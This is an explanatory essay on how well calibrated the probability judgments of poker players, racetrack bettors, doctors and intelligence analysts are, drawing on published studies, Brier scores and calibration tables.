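Poker offers a more precise test, because a computer can calculate the true odds. Early in a hand, a player sees only their own two cards and perhaps some shared ones, and can't calculate in their head exactly how likely they are to hold the best cards at the end. In *Probability estimation in poker*, Liley and Rakow (2010) asked 69 moderately experienced players to estimate this probability in three studies, then compared their estimates with the true probabilities.

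This comparison removes most of the luck that complicates the bridge studies. If a player says 60% when the true chance is 55%, a researcher can see the error from that one judgment. Using only wins and losses, the researcher would need about 400 independent hands to detect it reliably.

For more than five-sixths of the players, the correlation between their estimates and the true probabilities was above 0.8. A high correlation doesn't guarantee good calibration, since someone who added 20 percentage points to every true probability would have a perfect correlation. But Liley and Rakow found that the players overestimated their chances only slightly, and mainly when the true probability was below 70%.

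They gave a little too much weight to their own two cards and too little to the number of opponents, which can matter a great deal. In Texas hold 'em, a pair of aces wins about 85% of the time against one opponent with random cards, but only about 31% of the time against nine if everyone stays in until the end. In Keren's terms, this looks like a fault in the players' mental models, because the players paid too little attention to what other people might be holding.

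Liley and Rakow note that several conditions usually associated with good calibration were missing. Feedback in poker is less complete than in bridge. A player who folds early often never learns whether their cards would have won, and one who stays in may lose with an excellent hand. So the poker players made fairly accurate estimates with worse feedback than the amateur bridge players had. But the two tasks differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Poker players can also learn the odds from books, software and televised games that display each player's chance of winning, so they don't need to work them out from wins and losses.

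When Liley and Rakow averaged the players' estimates for each hand, the correlation with the true probabilities rose to 0.96 because some of the individual errors canceled out. Similar canceling makes it difficult to learn about individual bettors from racetrack betting.

### Racetrack odds as probabilities

Many racetracks use pari-mutuel betting, in which the bettors determine the odds. Suppose they stake £1,000 on a race, including £250 on one horse, and the operator keeps £150. If that horse wins, the people who backed it share the remaining £850, so each £1 returns £3.40. Researchers treat the horse's share of the total stakes, here 25%, as the crowd's probability that it will win. They can then draw a calibration curve from the results of thousands of horses.

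In *Odds Adjustments by American Horse Race Bettors*, Griffith (1949) applied this approach to 519 races at three American tracks in the spring of 1947, and to selected groups of horses from another 867 races that August. The odds were informative, but bettors put too much money on horses with a low chance of winning and too little on those with a high chance, with the change occurring at a probability of about 20%. In a doctoral thesis on betting markets, David McDonald reports that later studies found the same pattern, known as the favorite-longshot bias, in several countries. If we treat the crowd's probabilities as beliefs, the crowd is underconfident.

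Other researchers found hardly any error. In *An Assessment of the Quality of Subjective Probability Judgements*, Bruce and Johnson (1999) analyzed bets on 19,396 horses in the British pari-mutuel market to see whether people's judgments in real life resemble those in experiments. In a 2001 article that seems to have grown out of this work, Johnson and Bruce reported no significant difference between the bettors' probabilities and how often the horses won. They thought bettors might be skilled in much the same way as weather forecasters, who also make frequent forecasts about uncertain events. Hoerl and Fallin found a similar result in 1974 but credited it to the money at stake. Racetrack bettors get both frequent outcomes and strong financial incentives, so we can't tell which of the two was responsible for their good calibration.

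Better evidence for feedback comes from Johnson, O'Brien and Sung (2010), who studied 16,344 horses in 1,671 races. At the track they examined, a horse's position in the starting stalls had a large effect on its chances. The managers kept trying to change this effect, sometimes between two consecutive races and often without telling anyone. Bettors nonetheless adjusted to most of the changes over six years. Money at stake can motivate people to look for such changes, but they still need information to identify them, and the race results were probably an important source.

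### From the crowd to the individual

A crowd's average forecast can be well calibrated even if its members are not. Suppose two bettors with equal stakes assess many horses that each have a 30% chance of winning. For half the horses, the first bettor says 10% and the second says 50%, and for the other half they swap. Both are overconfident, because the horses they rate at 10% and the horses they rate at 50% all win about 30% of the time. Yet the average of their probabilities is always 30%, which is perfectly calibrated.

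Johnson and Bruce noted that opposite biases in different bettors might cancel out. The economist Colin Camerer replied to such arguments that most of the biases psychologists have found push people in the same direction, in which case averaging would not remove them. If he is right, accurate odds show that the bettors who control most of the money don't share a large error, though they still don't show how well calibrated any one of those bettors is.

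The odds also give more weight to people who bet more. McDonald describes a study by Sobel and Raines that separated "serious" bettors, who come on weeknights and place larger and more complicated bets, from casual ones. The favorite-longshot bias was much smaller in races with a higher proportion of serious bettors. *The Favorite Longshot Midas* adds that many bettors are thought to use algorithms trained on databases of past races, so some of the crowd's accuracy may come from those algorithms rather than from human judgment.

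A bet reflects a person's tastes as well as their beliefs. Someone may back a horse at long odds because they enjoy the small chance of a big win, while knowing that it will probably lose. Snowberg and Wolfers tried to separate taste from misjudgment using data from more than 865,000 North American races. They fitted a model based on taste and another based on misjudged probabilities to simple bets on the winner, then used both to predict the odds on more complicated bets, such as naming the first two horses in order. The misjudgment model made better predictions. But it represented the whole crowd as a single imaginary bettor, so it also doesn't show how well calibrated individual bettors are.

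To learn about individual bettors, researchers have to ask them. *The Influence of Presentation Order on Probability Judgments* reports an experiment with 54 contestants in a betting tournament at an American racetrack, who wrote down their own odds for every horse before each of 11 races. When the experimenters changed the order of the printed information about an earlier race, most of the gamblers gave different probabilities. A person who gives one horse two different probabilities on the same evidence can't be right both times, though this doesn't measure calibration directly. The gamblers were experienced and regularly bet on this kind of event, in a market whose combined odds had looked highly accurate.

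## Clinicians

A doctor who sends a patient home with antibiotics may never find out what was wrong with them, whereas a racetrack bettor knows which horse won within minutes. Researchers often contrast doctors with weather forecasters, describing doctors as poorly calibrated despite long training and plenty of practice. That description fits some medical judgments much better than others.

### Pneumonia and sore throats

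In the best-known study, *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1981, reprinted in 2009), physicians at an outpatient clinic estimated, before seeing X-ray results, the probability that their patients had pneumonia. The estimates were much too high. When the physicians said 90%, only 20% of the patients had pneumonia, according to Dawson's review, *Cognitive Limitations and Methods for Improving Judgments* (1995). A blog post, The Behavioral Scientist's *Who's more accurate*, quotes a book that gives about 15%. Even if 20% is right, the 90% estimates would have an average Brier score of 0.65, far worse than always saying 50%.

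Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead found, however, that the physicians responded to differences in how well particular symptoms predicted pneumonia, and that they appeared to use the base rate correctly. So their estimates had some resolution, and were wrong mainly because they were too high. The result at 90% is only one point on a calibration curve, and the physicians may not have given that estimate often.

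One possible reason doctors overestimate the probability of disease is that they pay too little attention to reassuring signs. *Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1983) reported that physicians misused normal findings when they treated patients with a cough. Dawson describes the physicians as using abnormal findings but not normal ones. A doctor who raises the probability of pneumonia because of a fever, but doesn't lower it when the lungs sound clear, will overestimate it on average.

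Dawson describes an even larger error in a study by Poses and colleagues, in which experienced physicians estimated the probability that adults with sore throats had a streptococcal infection. Their estimates averaged 62%, but only 8% of the patients were infected. The physicians were also only modestly good at telling infected patients from uninfected ones. In a pair with one of each, the infected patient would have the higher estimate about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers call this measure discrimination, and it's closely related to resolution.

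### Before and after a test

In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners, mostly physicians. Each read descriptions of four patients and estimated the probability of a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The table shows the median answers and, in brackets, the ranges the researchers derived from published evidence.

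| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart, stress test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

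For pneumonia, most of the error was in the practitioners' estimates before the test. A negative X-ray should cut the odds of pneumonia to about a third of what they were, so someone who starts at 80%, or odds of four to one, should end at about 57%. The practitioners ended close to that, at 50%, so the size of their adjustment was reasonable. With the stress test, they also misjudged the evidence. A positive result should roughly double the odds of heart disease, but their answers implied that it multiplied them by about 21.

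Experience helped only a little. The residents had typically practiced for a year and a half, and the other practitioners for 11 years. Fully trained physicians gave lower, more accurate starting probabilities than residents for breast cancer (2% vs. 5%) and heart disease (5% vs. 10%). For pneumonia, their starting probability was slightly higher and less accurate (85% vs. 80%).

Morgan and colleagues compared answers about imaginary patients with published averages, so they didn't measure calibration directly. Many of the practitioners worked in academic hospitals, where disease is more common than in the general population. That might explain part of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold error about breast cancer in a woman with no symptoms or special risk factors.

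Other studies found the same error. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports on 414 family physicians in Istanbul. Their median estimate before testing was 10% for breast cancer, against 0.2% in the published evidence, and 5% for colorectal cancer, against 0.06%. The error was much smaller in *Healthcare providers consistently overestimate the diagnostic probability of ventilator-associated pneumonia*, a survey about pneumonia in patients on ventilators, where the median answer was 20% and the published figure was 16%. But only 26% of the people invited to take that survey responded, and a fifty-fold overestimate like the one for breast cancer isn't possible when the true figure is 16%.

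### Easy and difficult cases

Kelly and Mandel's *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* lists healthcare as one of the fields where poor calibration is common, citing Meyer and colleagues (2013) among others. The hard-easy effect is part of the problem.

*Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies* reports a recent experiment in which 127 physiotherapists diagnosed three virtual patients and rated their confidence out of 100.

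| Case | Average confidence | Share choosing the most popular diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 76 | 94% |
| Medium | 62 | 44% |
| Difficult | 63 | 42% |

If each case had only one right answer, at most 44% of the physiotherapists were right about the medium case and at most 42% about the difficult one, so they were overconfident about both. If the most popular answer to the easy case was right, they were underconfident about that one. With only three cases, the exact sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy mean little, and a confidence rating isn't quite the same as a probability.

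Confidence is also a poor guide to which doctor to trust. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, internal medicine residents' average confidence explained only 3% of the variation in their average accuracy. This may be partly because residents with similar training don't differ much in ability. They also seem to have had trouble recognizing their mistakes. They wanted to consult another source in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that could be due to chance.

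*Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience in Facial Melanoma* (2025) reported more encouraging results. Participants did better on the cases they felt sure about, and their confidence was about equally reliable at every level of experience. High-confidence diagnoses were right 76% to 80% of the time in all four experience groups.

### Heart attacks, intensive care and cancer survival

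Dawson's review also covers judgments that physicians made well. In the table, perfect discrimination would be 1.

| What physicians predicted | Discrimination | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Streptococcal sore throat | 0.67 | Much too high |
| Pneumonia in outpatients (Dawson and Speroff) | 0.73 | Poor |
| Heart attack in emergency patients with chest pain | 0.87 | Generally good, but too high between 30% and 70% |
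| Death in intensive care | 0.83–0.90 | Variable |
| Survival of seriously ill hospital patients for two and six months | 0.78 | Predicted too many deaths |

Heart attacks and deaths are easier to confirm than pneumonia, and hospitals usually find out about them soon, so the better results for these outcomes are what we'd expect if feedback improves calibration. Intensive care is weaker evidence for this. Physicians there were very good at telling which patients were in most danger, but their calibration varied from study to study, even though death is a clear outcome. And if doctors withdraw treatment from patients they expect to die, some of their predictions will come true partly because of that withdrawal.

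Clear outcomes can also mislead clinicians who generalize from their own patients. Detmer and colleagues asked surgeons to estimate the death rate for their hospital's whole surgical service. Dawson reports that surgeons in dangerous specialties such as neurosurgery gave estimates more than twice as high as surgeons in safer ones such as plastic surgery. The surgeons knew about deaths among their own patients, but those patients weren't typical of the service.

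Cancer specialists produced one of the best results. Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, studied 11 oncologists at a Sydney hospital. For each new patient with incurable cancer, the oncologist considered a group of similar patients and estimated the survival times that 90%, 50% and 10% of them would reach. Half of the 102 patients lived at least as long as the middle estimate. Ten percent died sooner than the shortest estimate, and 17% outlived the longest. The range between those two estimates should have contained 80% of the survival times but contained about 73%.

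The oncologists couldn't predict when a particular patient would die. Only 29% of their middle estimates were within a third of the actual survival time, and the rest were too pessimistic roughly as often as too optimistic. Their estimates were well calibrated but had limited resolution. They were still useful, because a patient who hears "about half of people like you live between six months and two years" can plan around that.

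These patients typically lived for a year, so the oncologists were well calibrated despite slow feedback. The form of the question may have helped, because it was about a group, which let the oncologists use published survival statistics, and because giving a middle estimate was similar to dividing outcomes into equally likely halves, which worked well for the Denver weather forecasters. However, the oncologists recorded estimates for only half of the eligible patients. Stockler and colleagues think these were probably the more straightforward cases, so the results may exaggerate the oncologists' accuracy.

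Doctors did worse with patients who were closer to death. Stockler and colleagues describe an earlier study by Christakis and Lamont of 468 hospice patients who typically lived for 24 days. Doctors overestimated survival by more than a third in 63% of cases and underestimated it by a similar margin in 17%. Many of these doctors were generalists with less experience of advanced cancer. The standard was also strict, since a third of 24 days is only eight days. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* also criticizes this measure for allowing only very small errors when the predicted survival is short but large ones when it is long.

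### How a doctor loses the answer

A doctor might go on overestimating pneumonia for years because feedback gets lost. For example, a woman might visit a clinic with a fever and a cough, and her doctor might write "probable pneumonia" in her notes. Some feedback is already lost, because nobody can later check whether "probable" meant 55% or 90%. Many doctors don't think in numbers. One of Morgan and colleagues' participants said that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine".

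Dawson notes that cost, ethics and practical concerns often stop clinicians from ordering the most decisive test, as in outpatient pneumonia. Physicians at one clinic relied on X-rays to diagnose pneumonia but didn't order them for every patient who had it. They then gave the most weight to signs common among the cases their X-rays revealed. Those signs predicted pneumonia less well than signs common among all cases, including those the physicians missed.

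Suppose our doctor skips the X-ray and prescribes antibiotics, and the woman recovers within a week. The doctor may take this as proof of pneumonia, but the woman would probably also have recovered from a viral infection without any drugs. Even an X-ray might not have helped much, since 72.5% of practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' study said they would prescribe antibiotics after a negative one. If the woman gets worse instead, she may go to a hospital or another doctor, and the first doctor may assume that she recovered. With cancer, a mistake may not be discovered until years later.

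Even the test meant to settle a diagnosis can be inconclusive, whereas a forecaster can get a much clearer answer from a rain gauge. *Developing a diagnosis calculator to estimate the probability of bacterial pneumonia* states that no test for pneumonia is definitive. In *Pulse Oximetry as an Aid to Rule Out Pneumonia*, two radiologists agreed on 85% of chest X-rays overall, but their rate of agreement on positive findings was only 60%. In *Accuracy of the diagnosis of pneumonia in Canadian pediatric emergency departments*, panels of seven reviewed 247 possible cases of childhood pneumonia, eventually with full follow-up information, and all seven panelists independently reached the same diagnosis in only 30% of the cases.

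### A record that looks better than it is

Selective testing can make a badly calibrated doctor look well calibrated. Suppose a doctor gives each of 100 patients an 80% probability of pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics to all of them, but orders X-rays only for the 40 who look sickest. For simplicity, assume the X-rays are always right.

| Patients | Number | Number with pneumonia | Share with pneumonia |
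|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| No X-ray | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The doctor's 80% should have been 30%, an error of 50 percentage points. If we look only at the 40 patients who were X-rayed, it should have been 60%, and the error appears to be 20 points. If the other 60 patients recover and the doctor counts them as correct diagnoses, the record becomes 84 correct out of 100, and the doctor seems to have been slightly underconfident.

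The bias can also go the other way. A doctor who treats obvious cases immediately and orders X-rays only for doubtful ones will see a higher proportion of negative results than if every patient had been X-rayed. In either case, more experience won't correct the doctor's estimates, because each new batch of patients is skewed in the same way. Researchers who study only tested patients have the same problem. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how it can spread through a whole field, because studies of diagnosed cases shape what doctors believe about a disease, which then affects which cases they diagnose.

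### Forecasting clinical trials

Clinical trials avoid some of these difficulties because investigators register their plans publicly and others can check what happened. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked lead investigators for three probabilities about their own newly registered trials.

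| Event | Trials | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant main result in the treatment's favor | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 |
| Closure on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 |

The investigators had some ability to predict the main result, with a discrimination of 0.76, but they were so overconfident that they scored no better than someone who always said 50%. Their forecasts of on-time closure were far worse, and almost all of the extra error came from poor calibration. Always stating the 13% base rate would have scored about 0.12.

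These trials seem to have gone worse than usual. In larger samples that Benjamin and colleagues used for comparison, 54% of trials recruited fully and 27% closed on time. Both figures are still well below the investigators' forecasts. Only 17% of invited investigators took part. Each made forecasts about a single trial, so the results describe the group's calibration and not any individual's.

The investigators had a personal stake in their trials, much like the bridge players who predicted their own results. Experts without that stake were less optimistic but no more skillful. *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, by Doussau, Kane and colleagues, starts from earlier research suggesting that experts can't predict which treatments will succeed. In one such test, 137 oncologists made forecasts about cancer trials in their own specialties. Their average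 forecast was 34%, and 40% of the trials succeeded, so as a group they estimated the base rate well. But they couldn't tell which trials would succeed. Their average Brier score was 0.29, and many of them would have scored better by forecasting 50% for every trial.

### Do high probabilities express caution?

When doctors say a patient has a 90% chance of pneumonia, they may mean "we should treat this" and believe the true probability is lower. Missing a case can be fatal, while an unnecessary course of antibiotics usually does much less harm. Experts in other fields also have reasons to skew their estimates. *Bias and asymmetric loss in expert forecasts* describes a classic study of property assessors in a California town, who had an incentive to keep their valuations low because overvaluing a house risked a long and expensive appeal.

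This explanation has some support in medicine. Dawson cites two studies, by Wallsten and by Poses, in which physicians gave higher probabilities to outcomes they particularly wanted to avoid missing. Morgan and colleagues suggest that their practitioners may have overestimated the probability of infection especially badly because doctors often have good reason to prescribe antibiotics even when an infection is only moderately likely.

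But a doctor can be cautious without inflating the probability. If missing pneumonia is nine times as bad as giving unnecessary antibiotics, treatment is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 10%. A doctor who believes the probability is 20% can say so and still prescribe the drugs. In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski found that most physicians acted as though they had such a cutoff, treating patients above it as having pneumonia and those below it as not having it. The cutoffs differed greatly between physicians, perhaps because they disagreed about how bad each error was, or because a probability such as 40% meant something different to each of them.

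Caution also can't explain errors on questions that involve no patient. Morgan and colleagues asked practitioners about an imaginary disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the one sick person and about 50 healthy people would test positive, so a person with a positive result has roughly a 2% chance of having the disease. The practitioners' median answer was 95%.

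The most direct evidence comes from interviews with 25 physicians about *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a dangerous lung infection in people with weak immune systems. *Interpretation of results of PCR and B-D-glucan for the diagnosis of Pneumocystis* reports that they typically overestimated how common the disease was by 16 percentage points, and its probability after two laboratory tests by 22 and 27 points. Specialists in the disease made the same kind of error. After the researchers presented their study's results, the typical error in estimating how common the disease was fell to two points, and the typical estimates after the tests were three points too low.

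The infection was just as dangerous after the presentation as before it, so fear of missing a case is unlikely to have caused most of the original error. Despite years of treating patients, the physicians seem to have believed that the disease was more common than it was, and they changed their minds after a single presentation showed them the frequencies. They may simply have repeated figures they had just heard, and the interviews don't show whether the improvement lasted.

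## Intelligence analysts and national security officials

Intelligence analysts, like doctors, usually express uncertainty in words, and few ever see a tally of how their judgments turned out. Researchers often describe both groups as poorly calibrated, but studies of analysts and other security officials have found errors in both directions. Canadian analysts were underconfident. American estimates about the spread of nuclear weapons were extremely overconfident in the late 1950s and fairly well calibrated a few years later. In a large survey, officials from NATO countries and their partners were so overconfident that most would have scored better by answering 50% every time.

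### Turning a sentence into a score

Intelligence agencies seldom publish probabilities, so a researcher usually has to turn sentences into numbers before scoring them. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied a Canadian government unit that had already taken this step. Between 2005 and 2011, 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa put numbers beside the forecasts in internal versions of their reports, and left the numbers out of the finished versions. A judgment went through four stages on its way to a score:

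1. The analyst classified it, and a manager had the final say. Of 3,881 judgments, 2,315 were outright forecasts. The rest explained events or described what would follow if something else happened first.
2. The analyst gave each forecast one of nine values between 0 and 10. "Very unlikely" became 1, for example, and "almost certain" became 9. Forecasts worded with "could" or "might" got no number, which left 1,943.
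3. Two experts from outside the division decided whether each event had happened. Both of them checked the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90%. About a fifth of all the forecasts were too imprecise for a clear answer.
4. Mandel and Barnes set those aside, along with 48 others that came from teams or lacked information, and compared the remaining 1,514 with the outcomes.

About a third of the outright forecasts therefore never received a score, and vague wording could have hidden some poor forecasts. To check, Mandel and Barnes counted every "could" and "might" as 50%. The average Brier score rose from 0.074 to 0.097, still far better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

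### The Canadian forecasts

The uncertainty term for these forecasts was 0.240, the same as for the 50 hypothetical claims in the first section, so we can compare the two directly.

| | Calibration term | Resolution term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical overconfident person | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.224 |
| Canadian analysts | 0.016 | 0.182 | 0.074 |

Mandel and Barnes describe the analysts' calibration as very good. That seems generous, since it's only slightly better than the hypothetical person's and corresponds to a typical gap of almost 13 percentage points between probability and frequency. The analysts stood out for their resolution, with 94% of their forecasts on the right side of 50%.

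The analysts also erred in the opposite direction from the hypothetical person. They were underconfident by 7.6 percentage points on average, so someone who took their numbers literally would have expected them to be right about 86% of the time. They rarely hedged with forecasts between 40% and 60%, but their probabilities were less extreme than their accuracy justified.

Senior analysts were better than junior analysts at separating events that happened from events that didn't (discrimination of 0.951 compared with 0.909), but they were no less underconfident.

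The result held in a larger set of reports. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), the same two researchers collected 3,622 forecasts and were able to translate the analysts' words into numbers for 2,013 of them. Those 2,013 forecasts were again underconfident, with very good discrimination. The other 1,609 were too imprecise to translate, an even larger share than in the earlier study.

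### American estimates of nuclear intentions

*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller, 2021) examined almost 200 US assessments of whether particular countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. The assessments appeared between 1957 and 1966 in National Intelligence Estimates, the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative reports. Close to 80% of them were correct overall, but accuracy changed sharply over the period. The table gives the main results from Miller's online appendix.

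| Stated probability | 1957–58: number | 1957–58: share that came true | 1960–66: number | 1960–66: share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0% | 35 | 9% |
| 20% | 3 | 0% | 25 | 16% |
| 75% | 17 | 35% | 33 | 76% |
| 95% | 5 | 80% | 11 | 82% |
| 100% | 14 | 43% | 31 | 94% |

In the first two years, fewer than half of the statements that the estimates presented as certain were true. By the 1960s, the estimates' stated confidence closely matched their accuracy at most confidence levels. The calibration term, calculated from the appendix's full figures, fell from about 0.19 to about 0.01.

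The agencies became better calibrated because they were right much more often, not because they became less confident. In the same figures, average confidence was 86% in 1957–58 and 89% in 1960–66, if we count a 20% forecast as 80% confidence that the event won't happen. Over the same period, the share of assessments on the right side of 50% rose from 50% to 86%.

Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures and tests several other explanations. A change in the mix of countries doesn't explain it, because assessments of the same countries improved. New spy satellites mostly photographed other countries' nuclear programs, and a photograph reveals little about a government's intentions anyway. The share of assessments too vague to test was slightly lower in the 1960s, so the agencies hadn't switched to safer wording. Membership of the board that supervised the estimates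 changed between 1957 and 1958 but not noticeably between 1958 and 1960, when accuracy rose from 56% to 92%.

That timing also limits what the analysts could have learned from. The estimates normally looked ten years ahead, so many of the forecasts from 1957 and 1958 had years left to run in 1960. The analysts had probably noticed that countries such as Sweden and Japan weren't behaving as predicted, which is weaker evidence than a final outcome but arrives much sooner. The improvement was far larger for the countries that the agencies had identified as intelligence targets in 1958, so better information may have mattered as much as any lesson about confidence.

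### When readers have to supply the numbers

A third study of real reports had less favorable results. According to Friedman's (2025) summary in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Stastny and Lehner found that 99 forecasts by US analysts were overconfident in some areas, underconfident in others and poorly calibrated overall.

The analysts hadn't stated numerical probabilities, so Stastny and Lehner asked five other experienced analysts to read the reports and estimate the probability that each one implied. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more. Some of the poor calibration may therefore come from the readers, who had also given their own forecasts before reading the reports.

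Events that the readers rated between 60% and 80% happened only a third of the time, and only one of the 29 events rated between 20% and 40% happened. Both sets of probabilities were too high, although the first error looks like overconfidence and the second like underconfidence. Part of the reason may be that the researchers had to replace phrases such as "widespread violence" with precise tests, such as a minimum number of deaths within a week, which fewer events would pass. However, the reports did no better on 28 questions that kept the original loose wording.

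### A survey of 1,894 officials

Friedman's own study is much larger than the other three and doesn't use real reports. Between 2015 and 2023, he surveyed 19 groups of students at four institutions that train security officials: the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, Canada's college for senior officers and Norway's school for defense intelligence. Many of the students were officers on their way to the rank of colonel, and 27% were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and other parts of government. In most groups, more than 90% took part, partly because the survey was in the curriculum and gave each person feedback on their biases.

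Each official judged 30 to 40 statements, for a total of 63,130 judgments. Most concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. About 2,500 were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. The table shows how often statements were true when officials answered in percentages.

| Stated probability | Share true |
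|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |

(Friedman's introduction gives 58% for the third row.) When officials claimed complete certainty by answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than if they had always said 50%. About one in six did worse than the expected score from picking probabilities at random. Friedman calculates that 96% would have scored better if they had made every answer less certain. Officials who gave more extreme answers tended to be less accurate than their classmates. A group of 775 members of the public who took one of the surveys online was about as overconfident as the officials, while volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, were much less overconfident.

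Overconfidence explains only part of the officials' bad score, because the questions were also hard for them. When officials said 90%, their answers had an average Brier score of about 0.35. If they had instead said 57%, the share of those statements that were true, they would have scored 0.245, barely better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50%. Friedman is right that the officials could tell true statements from false ones to some extent, since the share of true statements rises with the stated probability, but it rises slowly.

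### A lean towards "true"

The officials made larger errors when they gave high probabilities than when they gave low ones. Statements they rated at 90% were true 33 percentage points less often than they expected, while statements they rated at 10% were true 22 points more often. This difference could be an accident of how Friedman chose the statements, because respondents will seem too ready to believe things if a survey happens to include many plausible falsehoods.

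He ruled this out with an experiment. Half of the respondents might be asked the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half would be asked the same question with the two groups reversed. Only one of the statements can be true, so the average answers should add up to 100%, or slightly less to allow for a tie. Across 280 such questions, the total averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% for 244 of them.

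On average, officials overrated whichever statement they saw by about five percentage points, which is almost exactly enough to explain the uneven errors. If they had been equally overconfident in both directions, by about 27 or 28 points, an extra bias of five or six points towards "true" would produce gaps of 33 and 22.

Friedman offers two possible causes. People may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or they may tend to agree with statements they are given. For either cause, he recommends asking analysts to divide their probability among several possibilities instead of judging one alone. His example is the aluminum tubes that Iraq was importing in 2002. American analysts concluded that the tubes were for enriching uranium, but they were for conventional rockets.

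The same tendency to overestimate how likely events are appears in some of the real reports. The readers in Stastny and Lehner's study gave probabilities that were too high for most kinds of event. Of the 43 nuclear assessments from 1957 and 1958, 32 predicted that a country would pursue nuclear weapons, and only 44% of those predictions were correct. The Canadian analysts showed no sign of this tendency, as their average probability was within one percentage point of the share of events that happened.

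### Two minutes of reading

Before the questions began, Friedman told 689 randomly chosen officials that earlier groups had been overconfident, showed them a calibration curve as evidence, and explained that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. The officials spent an average of two minutes on this material. Another 643 officials went straight to the questions.

The officials who read the information had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. They were also less confident on average (73% compared with 78%), and Friedman estimates that this extra caution accounts for 91% of the improvement. The estimate is rough (the plausible range starts at 65%), but it suggests that the reading did little to help officials work out which of their beliefs were sound.

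Two minutes of reading produced a real improvement, though a score of 0.274 is still worse than always saying 50%. Unlike weather forecasters, the officials learned about other people's errors, not their own. Each person took only one survey, so the experiment can't show whether the caution lasted. The advice worked because it was true of the group that received it. The same reading would probably have made the Canadian analysts' forecasts worse.

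### Why the studies disagree

Friedman's officials were even more overconfident when they made forecasts than when they judged facts, so the survey's focus on facts doesn't explain the contrast with the Canadian reports, which were about the future. Unfamiliarity with percentages doesn't explain it either, because some officials answered in the words that US intelligence agencies use, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time. Profession doesn't seem to matter much. Military officers and civilians performed about equally, and the main findings held at each of the four institutions, including the intelligence school, though Friedman doesn't report separate results for analysts.

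Formal feedback can't explain the difference, because neither group had much of it. Mandel and Barnes note that intelligence organizations rarely score their forecasts, and every group Friedman surveyed told him this kind of feedback was new to them. The Canadian analysts presumably followed the news from their regions and noticed some of their mistakes, but they reached a Brier score of 0.074 without anyone regularly showing them a calibration curve.

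A more promising idea is that careful, reviewed work is underconfident and quick answers are overconfident. A manager and often several colleagues reviewed each Canadian forecast, while Friedman's officials answered dozens of questions in one sitting. Friedman says the survey measures intuition, not real-world judgments. But review is evidently not enough to prevent overconfidence. The American nuclear estimates were also official products with a supervising board, and in 1957 and 1958 they were as overconfident as anything in the survey.

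Analysts can also be underconfident when they answer quickly. Before receiving any training, the 70 Canadian analysts in Kelly and Mandel's study took a short quiz about city populations, with no manager to satisfy. The researchers expected overconfidence, but the analysts were underconfident on true-or-false questions, which they answered correctly 80% of the time. They were overconfident when they gave ranges that should have contained the answer 90% of the time. Since the same people made opposite errors in a single session, we shouldn't treat either error as a fixed trait of the profession.

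The studies differ most in how often people were right. In the table, the figures for the Canadian analysts and for how often the officials were right are approximate. The table includes only the officials who didn't receive the extra information.

| Judgments | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear assessments, 1957–58 | 86% | 50% |
| Security officials, surveys | 78% | about 60% |
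| US nuclear assessments, 1960–66 | 89% | 86% |
| Canadian forecasts | about 86% | 94% |

Average confidence varies by 11 percentage points, while accuracy varies by 44. This is the hard-easy effect that Lichtenstein and colleagues found in the laboratory, and it explains most of the conflict without assuming that Canadian and American analysts differ in temperament.

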